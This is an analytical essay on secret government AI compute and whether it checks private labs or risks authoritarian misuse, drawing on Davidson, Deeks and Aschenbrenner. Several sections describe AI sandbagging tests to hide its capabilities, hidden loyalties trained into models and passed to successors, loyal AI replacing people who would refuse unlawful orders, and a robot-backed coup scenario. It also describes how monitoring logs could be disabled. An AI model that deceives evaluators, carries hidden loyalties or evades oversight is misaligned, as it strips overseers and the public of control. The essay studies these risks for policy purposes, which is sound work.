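# Secret government AI computing: a check on private labs or an authoritarian risk

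## What secret state compute is and what is claimed about it

Secret state compute is computing capacity that a government reserves for its classified AI work, whoever owns the buildings and the chips. The best-documented examples are American. In May 2024 Microsoft switched on a version of the AI company OpenAI's GPT-4 model for the US intelligence agencies. It runs on a cloud that has no internet connection and that only the US government can access. Microsoft spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). About 10,000 people could in theory use the system. The model is static. It can read the files analysts give it but doesn't learn from them, so one analyst's secrets cannot appear in another's answers. When the system went live, the agencies still had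 to test and accredit it.

By May 2026, US spy agencies were running their classified models mainly on Amazon's sealed clouds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using a model from the private lab Anthropic under a contract the two sides were still finalizing. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion expanding its government clouds, and the White House has backed a $9 billion request for more chips.

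Some people see this build-up as a check on the handful of private labs that make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Others fear that AI run in secret will escape oversight by legislatures, courts and the press, and that a president or a security service could use it against the public.

### Why the number of chips matters

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, thousands of chips work for weeks or months, passing text through the model and adjusting the weights until its output improves. Running the finished model is called inference. Each time someone asks it a question, chips use the weights to compute an answer piece by piece. A lab trains a given model once but needs inference for every question, document and task afterwards.

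Most of what the public knows about secret state compute concerns inference. The labs train models on their own machines and hand over the finished weights. This may change. Fortune (2026) mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data, and Amazon offers tools for training and customizing models on its government clouds.

The number of chips an agency has limits how much inference it can run, and so how much listening, reading and planning it can hand to AI at any moment. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and one chip has 190 gigabytes of memory. A single copy then needs at least six chips, so 6,000 chips can hold at most a thousand copies. One copy can serve many people at once, but they share its capacity, and a program that reads intercepted messages all day uses far more of it than an analyst who asks an occasional question. An agency with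 few chips can use AI to help its existing staff, but one with a very large stock might replace many of them, which matters to the argument about unchecked power.

The type of chip an agency's data centers were built to hold can also determine which AI supplier it chooses. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and in May 2026 a shortage of these chips kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using those versions on classified clouds. Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the previous generation of chips.

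### Classified networks, and why a commercial data center cannot simply join them

The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to how badly its disclosure would damage national security. Within each level, agencies also divide secrets into compartments, open only to cleared people who need to know them. An AI assistant that has absorbed a whole agency's files could undermine this separation by revealing them to any user. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told Fortune. The static model of 2024 was one attempt to address this problem.

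A classified network is a government network cut off from the public internet and cleared for secret or top-secret data. For cloud services the Pentagon uses a scale of Impact Levels, which reflect how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. Impact Level 6 covers data up to secret. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* sets out the main conditions:

- The provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government work, in a facility approved for classified processing.
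- The cloud may connect only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret data.
- Government tenants may share hardware if software keeps them apart, but customers from outside the federal government must be on physically separate machines.
- Staff with access to the data face US citizenship requirements.

Sources disagree about what Impact Level 7 covers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while DW says that Levels 6 and 7 both stop at secret. Breaking Defense is probably right, because Level 6 already goes up to secret, and the Pentagon's rulebook for cloud providers, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), refers customers with anything above secret to clouds that the intelligence agencies offer.

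These conditions explain why companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data center to classified work, since the building itself has to qualify. In October 2025 the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described tighter standards for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against radio signals. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is planning a computing hall that will be designed to meet those standards, which is easier than modifying a finished building. The newest chips also need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, so an older classified hall may be no more useful than a commercial one.

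Software is quicker to change than buildings, but changing it can still be slow. On a classified network, the swap from one model to another itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and a source close to the contractor Palantir called it "simple." But the replacement must first pass security reviews, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months."

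Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, spent its first year on open science before the laboratory moved it to a classified network in 2025. The laboratory, which has handled nuclear secrets since 1943, had planned the switch from the start (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the move still cut off a number of research projects.

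### Four kinds of control

Arguments about who controls government AI often run together four things that different parties can hold:

- Owning the machines means having legal title to the buildings and chips.
- Running the machines means administering them from day to day: installing software, opening and closing accounts, cutting the power.
- Holding the weights means having a copy of the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without asking its maker and, with the right skills, can retrain it.
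- Setting the terms of use means deciding, usually by contract, what users may do with the model.

Operational control is the practical power to run, change or switch off a system. It comes from operating the machines and holding the model's weights. Legal title and contract terms matter too, but someone has to enforce them.

The government has a computer at Los Alamos, run by a laboratory that a contractor manages. OpenAI supplied the weights of its o3 model, which a company representative brought there in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, in May 2025.

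Roles are divided differently in the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's model. A lawsuit put the details on record in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Outside companies provided the cloud. Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, after which it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users typed. Its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court found them to be "a purely contractual limit" with no technical means of enforcement. A Pentagon memo of March 2026 had claimed that the company might disable the model during a military operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's April reply that it had no "kill switch." The court's finding that Anthropic lacked this control rests largely on the company's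 own evidence, which the government did not rebut despite having strong reason to.

A model's maker still has some power over how it is used. Training shapes what a model will refuse to do, and this stays the same wherever the weights are run. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude when the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The maker also decides whether to supply the next model. Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software, so a customer that loses its supplier is left with the same model while others get newer ones. The court was concerned with the company that made the model. A company that runs the machines may have more control, since an administrator can do things that a distant supplier cannot.

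### The two claims, stated so that they can fail

The counterweight claim is that government-held compute limits the power of private AI labs. In testable form, the claim is that a government with its own classified compute can do important work, and check what the labs say about their models, in ways it could not if it had to use the labs' services on the labs' terms.

Evidence for this would include an agency keeping a model running after its maker objected, finding a dangerous flaw that the maker had missed or played down, switching suppliers without losing much, or training a competitive model itself. Evidence against it would include classified machines that stand idle or run outdated models because no lab will supply a better one, or a government that escapes dependence on a lab only to depend on a cloud company. The NSA's position in August 2026 is weak evidence for each side. DiMolfetta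 (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency had a leading part in testing the labs' models and wanted access to all of them, but through a voluntary program, which labs can decline to join.

A lab may have power over the government, for example by refusing to let the military use its model for some purpose. It may also have power over customers, workers and voters. Classified compute can reduce a lab's power over the government, but evidence of that is not evidence that it reduces the lab's power over the other groups.

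The authoritarian-risk claim is that secret state compute lets the executive act without effective checks. A testable version is that such compute makes it more likely that the executive can carry out surveillance, coercion or an unlawful extension of its power before anyone outside it can find out and intervene.

Evidence for this would include a classified AI program that overseers learned of only through a leak, a program that continued after a court or Congress had forbidden it, or the use of AI to replace staff who might have refused to do the work or reported it. Evidence against it would be cases in which an outside body learned of a use in time and stopped or changed it. The claim would also be weaker if the same abuse were just as easy with commercial machines and purchased data, because the secret compute would then add little.

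A lack of known abuses is weaker evidence than it seems, because successfully hidden abuses would also be unknown. This makes the claim that abuses occur hard to refute, which is a weakness in any claim. The fairer test is to look at who knew about secret programs that later became public, how early they knew, and what they were able to do.

Anthropic and the Pentagon made versions of these claims in their 2026 dispute, although they argued more about how models are used than about who holds the chips. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that guardrails were needed against "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

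Secret government computing can be both a check on private labs and an authoritarian risk, and sometimes the same fact supports both claims. When the Pentagon holds a copy of a model that the developer can neither monitor nor shut off, the company can no longer veto what an elected government does with it. The public also loses an outsider who might have objected. How much that matters depends on who else oversees the Pentagon's use of the model.

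### Who might be watching

These are the main American bodies that could oversee classified AI:

- The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, which by law must keep them informed of their activities.
- The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and write the yearly bill that authorizes its programs.
- The appropriations committees decide how much money agencies get, including for secret programs.
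- The Government Accountability Office audits federal programs for Congress.
- Inspectors general work inside the agencies and investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to rule on government requests for certain kinds of surveillance.
- The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, reviews counterterrorism programs for their effects on privacy and civil liberties.
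- The ordinary federal courts can rule on classified programs when someone with a right to sue brings a case.

Journalists and whistleblowers have no formal powers of oversight, but these bodies sometimes learn of a problem from them.

### What evidence exists

Spending and contract records are the strongest evidence of who owns what, but much of the relevant budget is classified. The public knows about the $9 billion request because current and former officials described it to reporters. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put AI on its classified networks. It did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying, according to Breaking Defense.

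Court records contain sworn detail that no press release would include, but they exist only where somebody sues, and they cover what the parties disputed. The Anthropic case established what the company could not do to its model. It could establish much less about how the Pentagon had used the model, because Anthropic had never been able to see that use.

Officials' statements are often incomplete and can conflict. At a public hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. An unnamed official gave a milder account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), saying that the model had identified certain weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic both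 declined to comment. Outsiders cannot tell which of these very different accounts is closer to the truth. Officials sometimes refuse to answer at all, as in 2024, when the CIA's technology chief would not tell Fortune (2024) whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

Historical files are fuller, but agencies tend to release them decades late, and the best-known cases are the ones that leaked or drew an investigation. Experiments are limited because outside researchers can test only the models that labs sell to the public or release for download. The government may be running different models, so a refusal measured on a commercial model may not occur on a classified one. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has looser terms of use than the commercial Claude, and its monitoring software can record a risky request but cannot block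 it.

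## The arguments for each view and what they assume

The best-known argument for putting the strongest AI in government hands is *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It discusses superintelligence, which is AI much smarter than people, and the stage before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all kinds of mental work. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

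He didn't think this had to mean nationalization. The labs might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Events so far look more like that than a merger, since the labs still compete with one another and sell their models to the military and the spy agencies.

For much of the essay, Aschenbrenner explained why he doubted that any private company could keep its weights from Chinese intelligence, and why he expected competing startups to rush through the most dangerous period. More relevant to the counterweight claim, he thought it plausible that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could overthrow the US government, even without the help of the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. He argued that Americans keep the government's nuclear weapons in check through a constitution, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting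 companies build their own arsenals, and he wanted the same institutions to control superintelligence.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed the idea by recommending a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

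### From government compute to a check on the labs

The counterweight argument assumes that the government has some AI capacity of its own and that the labs stay private. A merged project could hardly be a counterweight to the labs, because it would absorb them.

A government with its own chips and a copy of a model's weights can test what the lab says about the model. Such tests matter because a lab knows far more about its models than outsiders do and may not want to share what it knows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a lab's leaders could have a model deliberately do badly on tests to hide how capable it is. Auditors whose own AI is much weaker than the lab's might never notice.

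The same chips and weights also protect the government if a supplier decides to stop serving it. Grogan (2026) makes this case for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. A company can cut off an online service, but it cannot take back weights the government already holds. Grogan also thinks that open-weight models have caught up with the best commercial ones, which is doubtful. The argument about control doesn't depend on that claim, but if the claim is wrong, the government might have secure access only to weaker models.

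A government with its own AI computing could still function if a lab tried to seize power. Suppose a lab's leaders used their strongest model to break into military networks. A government that rented all its AI from that lab would have to defend itself with the attacker's product. One with independent capacity could look for the intrusion, repair its systems and keep its forces running.

The last step in the argument is that elected officials should control the use of force, which is why Hegseth objects to a supplier's veto. If armies come to depend on AI, a company that can withdraw it can influence when the country fights.

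### What chips cannot do without models

The best objection to this argument is that a government needs more than chips. A state that still gets its models from the labs may be a weak counterweight to them. This objection weakens some steps more than others.

Testing still works on the model a lab hands over, but the lab may have a better one. Davidson and colleagues point out that labs use new models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had not released it in April 2025. They argue that if AI starts doing most AI research, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

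Protection against withdrawal survives until the government's copy is out of date.

Using a lab's model most weakens the government's ability to resist that lab if it turns hostile. If the lab's leaders have trained a hidden loyalty into the model, a government that copies the weights onto a classified network copies the loyalty too. Cutting the network off from the internet helps somewhat, since the lab cannot send the model new instructions, but the model could still have learned to behave differently when it recognizes a certain situation. Buying models from several labs, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for military AI, is a partial defense because one lab's model can check another's work.

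The argument about elected control is the strongest, because it concerns who gives the orders rather than who built the system. Overall, government compute is a fairly good check on a lab that withdraws from a contract, but a poor check on a lab that lies about what it has built.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the government should go further and run the only project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an institute for research on AI strategy, wrote it and call it a rough research note. It compares a single Western project with several on racing, security against theft, and concentration of power.

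A single project would end the race between Western labs. But regulators could also slow that race, and competition has benefits, such as giving labs a reason to scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research. A single project's effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling all the chips might widen the American lead and give the US time to slow down when development becomes dangerous, or it might prompt China to pool its own chips.

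The security argument is similar. A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it is also a more tempting target, so it might face more serious attacks, and earlier.

Hadshar and Davidson are less torn about power. They argue that a single project would have no rival with both the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would be under little pressure to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the White House, because the president's limited attention would not be split among several projects. Designers could build in checks and balances, but a government can reverse those policies more easily than it can get rid of a competitor. At the time of writing, Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan for stopping such a project from ignoring the checks once it had become very powerful.

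Their best guess was that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they stressed how unsure they were. They wrote that they might be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation could not restrain the labs. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at under 10 percent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks that risk is much greater may accept a concentration of power in exchange for less racing. They thought the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is bigger than the difference between one project and several.

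The effect of secret state compute depends on whether the labs stay independent. If they keep their own chips, staff and customers, a government with classified capacity adds another center of power, as the counterweight argument requires. If the government starts taking the labs' chips, or insists that they reserve their best models for the state, it moves toward the single project that Hadshar and Davidson worry about. This could happen without any announcement, over several years of contracts and emergency requests, and the government could describe each one as a way of balancing the labs.

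### How AI could help a president seize power

An executive coup is a seizure or unlawful extension of power by a head of government already in office. The leader usually does this gradually, packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law to move power to the executive, until nothing can stop them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave Venezuela as the clearest example of a healthy democracy where a leader completed this process. Established democracies have almost never had military coups, but he thinks they are more vulnerable to executive coups, even without AI.

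Such leaders have always depended on soldiers to follow orders, officials to do the paperwork, and workers to turn up, and this has limited them. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence in any of three ways.

*AI loyal to one leader.* In this scenario, tension with a rival power is high and the military is automating quickly. The president makes the reasonable-sounding argument that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. The developers train it to follow both the law and the president, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. Some years later, the president orders the machines to break up a protest, an order that human soldiers might have refused. After that, the president can ignore court rulings, replace officials who object and still be obeyed. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that this could work without a brilliant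 AI strategist, since the plan is obvious. He also thought that US law as written might not clearly forbid such an arrangement, because the Constitution's drafters did not anticipate robot soldiers.

The leader would not need every machine. Davidson based this on the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied military coups and concluded that they succeed when soldiers come to believe the coup has already won, because nobody wants to fight for the losing side. A tenth of the forces might be enough if they took the key buildings and the rest, human or machine, did nothing.

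*Hidden loyalties.* An AI system could seem to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. That person could have one generation of models build the same loyalty into the next, until models with that loyalty were running government offices or weapons. In 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work that coworkers would probably have noticed, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to get easier once AI does most of the development. Researchers have already trained small-scale versions of such deception into models. Hidden loyalties are less suited to an executive coup, because a president can often demand loyalty openly and justify this as the chain of command, which is easier than hiding it. Their use becomes more likely if officials gain so much control over development that they are in effect running a lab.

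With *exclusive access*, only a small group can use the strongest AI. It gives them better advice than their opponents have on which judges to challenge first, which laws have loopholes, and what message will persuade the public. A president could use that advice to get loyal AI systems into the army and the civil service. Davidson was much less sure that exclusive access could produce a coup without that step, unless superintelligence proves powerful enough to design and build a private arsenal.

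Of the three, exclusive access is the most relevant to secret state compute, since classification exists to restrict access. Two groups with the same model can also get very different results if one has many more chips. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 model, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from around 20 percent to around 80 percent when it used more computing power on each problem. A president's office with a large classified data center could therefore have an advantage even over rivals using the same model.

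They also estimate how many workers a given stock of chips could replace. By 2030, on one projection, the largest AI company might have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Each does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would be in use about 40 percent of the time, so together they would average roughly 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalents, day and night. On the same assumptions, a government with one percent of those chips could run between 10,000 and 100 million. The low end is the size of a medium-sized agency, and the high end is more people than any government employs. This range is too wide to be of much use in judging any particular data center.

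All of this assumes AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as strategy and hacking. The military scenarios also assume machines that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues were describing systems far more capable than those of April 2025. An agency that uses AI to summarize intercepted messages still needs most of its staff, who can still object.

Secrecy also matters less in some of these scenarios than one might expect. A president who demands obedient military AI is acting in public, which Davidson counted as an advantage for the president because there is no secret to expose. Classified computing would mainly hide what instructions the model had, what it was doing with them, and how capable it was.

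### Coups led by companies

Davidson and colleagues are just as worried about the people who run AI companies, which supports the counterweight side. The head of a lab has exclusive access from the start, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get it.

Private firms have rarely staged coups. Davidson mentioned the American fruit company that arranged one in a poor "banana republic", but knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried. He suggested that this is because arms makers would need soldiers to use their weapons, and soldiers are trained by the state and loyal to it, and because there are several arms makers, so one cannot act alone. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if only one or two labs led the field, their models might end up designing or running most of a country's weapons.

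A company still has the harder technical job because it has to hide the loyalty for years. Someone could find the old weights, run a test that did not exist when the lab trained the model, and expose the plan. Someone could also find evidence of it in the training records. The models that labs sell probably won't control drones directly either. Contractors will build hundreds of specialized systems, and the military will check them, if only because it worries about Chinese sabotage. Davidson saw points on both sides and did not say which kind of coup was more likely.

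Government compute would help against some company-led coups. Officials with their own capable models could search a lab's products for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces would keep working if the lab turned against them. But government compute would not stop a company with a monopoly on advanced AI from growing faster than the rest of the economy until it could legally buy control of most of what the country owns, a possibility that Davidson and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

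One of their scenarios is awkward for both sides. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier development into a single program, Project Prometheus, under an appointed director. He replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has this AI build loyalty to him into every later system, and no outside body has good enough AI to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends combat robots to the White House and takes over. Government ownership is supposed to bring AI under elected control, but here the government owns everything and an unelected director still controls it. If the person running the machines can act alone, government ownership may only transfer power from one unelected person to another.

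### Decisions hidden twice

Secret state compute can weaken the checks on an executive even if nobody wants to seize power. Ashley Deeks explained how in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. Deeks is a law professor who was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, according to the Miller Center source of the same name. The outer box is secrecy: the public, and often Congress and the courts, cannot see what national security agencies decide. The inner box is the AI, whose users, and even its programmers, generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. Someone who gets past the secrecy therefore still faces this second obstacle.

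Suppose an agency uses a model to rank people for surveillance. A woman near the top of the list does not know it exists. An inspector with the right clearance finds the list and asks why she is on it. The analyst can show the inspector the woman's score and the files the model read, but may be unable to say which files affected the score.

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, a short version of her argument, Deeks describes four values at stake: that the government acts lawfully and competently, can be held responsible, and justifies its decisions. The Miller Center's book excerpt, *Losing public law values*, discusses how AI affects them.

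Whether the executive acts legally depends heavily on its own lawyers, because national security cases seldom reach a court. A lawyer can ask an official what they considered, but it is harder to find out which factors affected a model's output, or whether a contractor trained the model on data that the government collected without a required warrant. Some laws give the president very broad permission, such as to use "necessary and appropriate force", and nobody knows how to turn that into instructions for software. Deeks expects influence to move from lawyers to engineers, who make choices about values when they build a system, whether or not they mean to. Even before modern AI, she recounts, the intelligence director's office misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and gave the surveillance court a false description.

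Deeks calls the accountability problem "double unaccountability". Outsiders already struggle to learn which agency is responsible for a secret act. After a drone strike kills civilians, for example, they may not know whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. With AI involved, the fault might also lie with whoever built the model, adjusted it for the task, supplied the data or trusted the model's answer. Some of these people work for contractors, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

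The duty to give reasons is the hardest to preserve. When a court or committee asks why a decision was made, an honest official might only be able to answer that the system recommended it. Having to explain a decision also makes people think about it first, so decisions may get worse without that requirement.

A decent reply to Deeks is that people are black boxes too. Officials forget, rationalize and lie about their reasons, and nobody can rerun a person's decision. An inspector who has the saved model and the original files can run an AI's decision again, change one fact and see whether the answer changes. The agency could do this for a thousand cases and look for a pattern, such as a preference for watching the president's critics. An AI decision may therefore be easier to examine than a human one. But the inspector would need a clearance, an exact copy of the model, and classified chips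 to run it on. If only the agency has those, the reply doesn't help much. The reasons for giving a government the means to test the labs' claims are also reasons for giving inspectors and Congress the means to test the government's claims.

### How many people a plan needs

A simple probability model can express the idea that AI removes a check by removing people. Suppose an unlawful plan needs *n* people, and each independently has a chance *p* of refusing or leaking. The chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

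Let *p* be 0.5 percent, so that 199 people in 200 comply. If the plan needs 1,000 people, the probability that it meets no resistance is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, each as likely to resist as before, the probability is 0.995²⁰, or about 90 percent.

The 0.5 percent figure is made up, and the result for the large group depends heavily on it. At 0.05 percent, the plan involving 1,000 people would go through quietly about 61 percent of the time.

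The assumption that people decide independently is also wrong, and it matters more. If Singh is right about coups, soldiers do what they expect other soldiers to do. Suppose that half the time the leader looks certain to win and nobody dares to refuse, and the other half each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 0.5 percent, but now all 1,000 people comply about half the time. The model also treats a single refusal as resistance, but a leader can often replace one person. If stopping the plan takes at least five refusals, the plan with 1,000 people succeeds about 44 percent of the time, even if people decide independently.

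| Assumption | Plan needing 1,000 people succeeds | Plan needing 20 people succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has an independent 0.5% chance of objecting, and one objection is enough | 0.7% | 90% |
| Same average, but half the time nobody dares to object | 50% | 91% |
| Independent 0.5% chance, but it takes five objections | 44% | almost 100% |

The smaller plan remains easier throughout, but the large one is much more likely to succeed than the simple model predicts. Big institutions have carried out terrible orders, which would be almost impossible if each person decided independently. People's influence on each other can also lead them to refuse, since one public refusal may show a thousand silent doubters that they are not alone, and many then refuse at once. The model also leaves out that a leader who needs only 20 people can choose the 20 most loyal. But each of the 20 probably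 understands the whole plan, while a clerk among the 1,000 may see only one harmless-looking piece and have nothing to report.

AI systems could also refuse, but unlike people, copies of one model all have the same weights, so given similar instructions they will mostly comply together or refuse together. If a lab has trained the model to refuse unlawful orders and the training works, the plan loses its whole workforce at once, but none of the copies will refuse if someone with the weights has retrained the model to obey.

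Software can log every request and answer, whereas people who conspire can avoid writing things down. Suppose the plan needs 20 people and 1,000 separate AI tasks, and each logged task has a 0.5 percent chance that an outside reviewer reads it, understands it and raises the alarm in time. The logs would cut the chance of no resistance from 90 percent to about 0.6 percent, slightly lower than for the original plan with 1,000 people. So audit logs could, in theory, make up for the loss of all the people that AI replaced.

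That depends on things that are hard to guarantee on a classified network. Whoever runs the machines may be able to switch off the logging or edit the record. The reviewers have to be outside the leader's control, or their chance of raising the alarm is close to zero however much they read. They also have to read the logs quickly, because a review two years later would be too late to stop what the logs record. Their judgments are not independent, so if one reviewer misses the pattern because each task looks routine, the others may miss it for the same reason. A leader could also use a record of every question that staff put to a model to find out who had been asking whether an order was legal. Davidson and colleagues want several trusted bodies to receive the logs, which would deal with some of these problems.

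### What would still stand in the way

The best objection to the authoritarian-risk argument is that controlling a data center would not bring a president close to being a dictator. Many people outside the plan, whom AI has not replaced, could still stand in the way.

Rival agencies are one possible check. The Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA have their own staff, systems and inspectors general, and they don't always trust each other. This matters a great deal in Singh's account of coups, because an agency that publicly refused to go along could destroy the impression that the leader had already won. But they all answer to the same president, so they check each other more than they check him. Deeks also thinks, at least at first sight, that AI makes both leaks and tension between agencies weaker checks.

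Federalism is probably sturdier. States and cities run American elections and employ most of the police, and a president cannot dismiss a governor. Deeks counts states and localities, along with foreign allies and technology companies, among those who can restrain the executive in secret matters, because they can withhold information or infrastructure that it needs. Most of them can't see into a classified network, so they would be reacting to what a system did rather than to its purpose.

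Elections don't depend on access to secrets in the same way. Voters would notice if a president ignored a court or postponed a vote, even though they may never hear of a surveillance program. Legislatures can also move fast when a leader acts openly. In December 2024, South Korea's legislature voted down the president's declaration of martial law within hours.

These constraints make a sudden seizure of power in the United States look difficult for now. They are less reassuring about slow changes, such as surveillance of opponents that gives the party in power a small advantage at each election. All of them also rely on people to carry out decisions. If a court orders a program to stop, an official has to stop it. At present thousands of people can do that or notice that it hasn't happened, but there might be very few if automation goes as far as Davidson and colleagues expect.

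### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree on only a few premises and have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner, who wanted a government project, wrote in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and that this should probably not happen again. He suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. Davidson and colleagues want government to build up technical expertise so that it can oversee the labs.

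- **Whether the old checks survive automation.** This is the most important one. Aschenbrenner trusted government with superintelligence because its checks have lasted for centuries, and his own example was generals who refuse illegal orders. If AI replaces the officers and soldiers who might refuse, that record says little about the future. If people keep the jobs in which refusal matters, his argument is much stronger.
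- **Who is more likely to abuse the power.** Supporters of government compute point out that voters can remove a president and can't remove the head of a lab. Critics answer that a president already has an army, a police force and a legal claim to be obeyed, and so has less left to acquire.
- **Whether government compute adds a center of power or replaces one.** The counterweight claim assumes that strong private labs will continue to exist. The authoritarian-risk claim gets stronger the more of their chips and models the state takes over.
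- **Whether overseers can see in.** Elected control means little if the only elected person who knows about a system is the president. Supporters tend to assume that committees and inspectors will have access. Deeks doubts that access is enough, since Congress has often struggled to understand complicated technical programs even when it was told about them.
- **How capable AI becomes, and how soon.** A lab cannot overthrow a government with a good research assistant, and a president cannot run an army with one. Both claims are at their most alarming if superhuman AI arrives quickly. If progress slows, secret state compute is a more ordinary problem of procurement, privacy and waste.

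## Spending and contract records: who owns and runs the machines

A government can act as a counterweight to private labs only if it has AI capacity of its own, but the authoritarian risk becomes more worrying as that capacity grows. Budget documents and company announcements show roughly how large it is. They also show that companies own most of the machines, although the Pentagon has asked for a great deal of money to change that.

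### Amazon's government clouds

Amazon opened its first cloud for top-secret data in 2014 and one for secret data in 2017, and has since added a second of each. In 2025 it announced an expansion that would cost up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity, a little more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The industry measures data centers by power because electricity often limits how many chips they can run.

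Amazon will spread this capacity across its Top Secret cloud, its Secret cloud, and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. It has not said how much each will get.

This is a private investment plan in which Amazon pays for construction and government agencies rent what it builds. The words "up to" leave Amazon free to build less if agencies rent less than it hopes.

### What 1.3 gigawatts could run

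If each AI chip needs 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, then 1.3 gigawatts (1.3 million kilowatts) would run about 590,000 chips.

The assumption of 2.2 kilowatts per chip is reasonable but slightly high for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, the type the spy agencies were short of in 2026. A rack of 72 of these chips draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, or about 1.7 to 1.8 per chip. Cooling and other overheads might add 10 to 20 percent, for a total of 1.8 to 2.2. At 1.8 kilowatts each, the same power would run about 720,000 chips. Newer chips tend to use more, and at 3 kilowatts each it would run only about 430,000. Amazon also plans to install its own Trainium chips, which have different power needs, so nobody outside the company can work out the exact number of chips.

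Whatever the right figure is, the classified share must be smaller, because GovCloud gets part of the capacity. Some of the machines will also run scientific simulations instead of AI models. Even a small share of this project would still be a lot of secret state compute. If a tenth of the 590,000 chips did classified AI work, those 59,000 chips could hold almost 10,000 copies of a model at once, on the earlier assumption that each copy needs six chips.

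OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Amazon's entire government expansion, once finished, would provide about two-thirds of that one lab's 2025 capacity, and many agencies would have to share it.

None of these figures shows how busy the machines are. Two agencies with the same number of chips could do very different amounts of work, since one might run them day and night while the other reserves them for a crisis and leaves them idle most of the time.

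### The $9 billion request and the hidden budget

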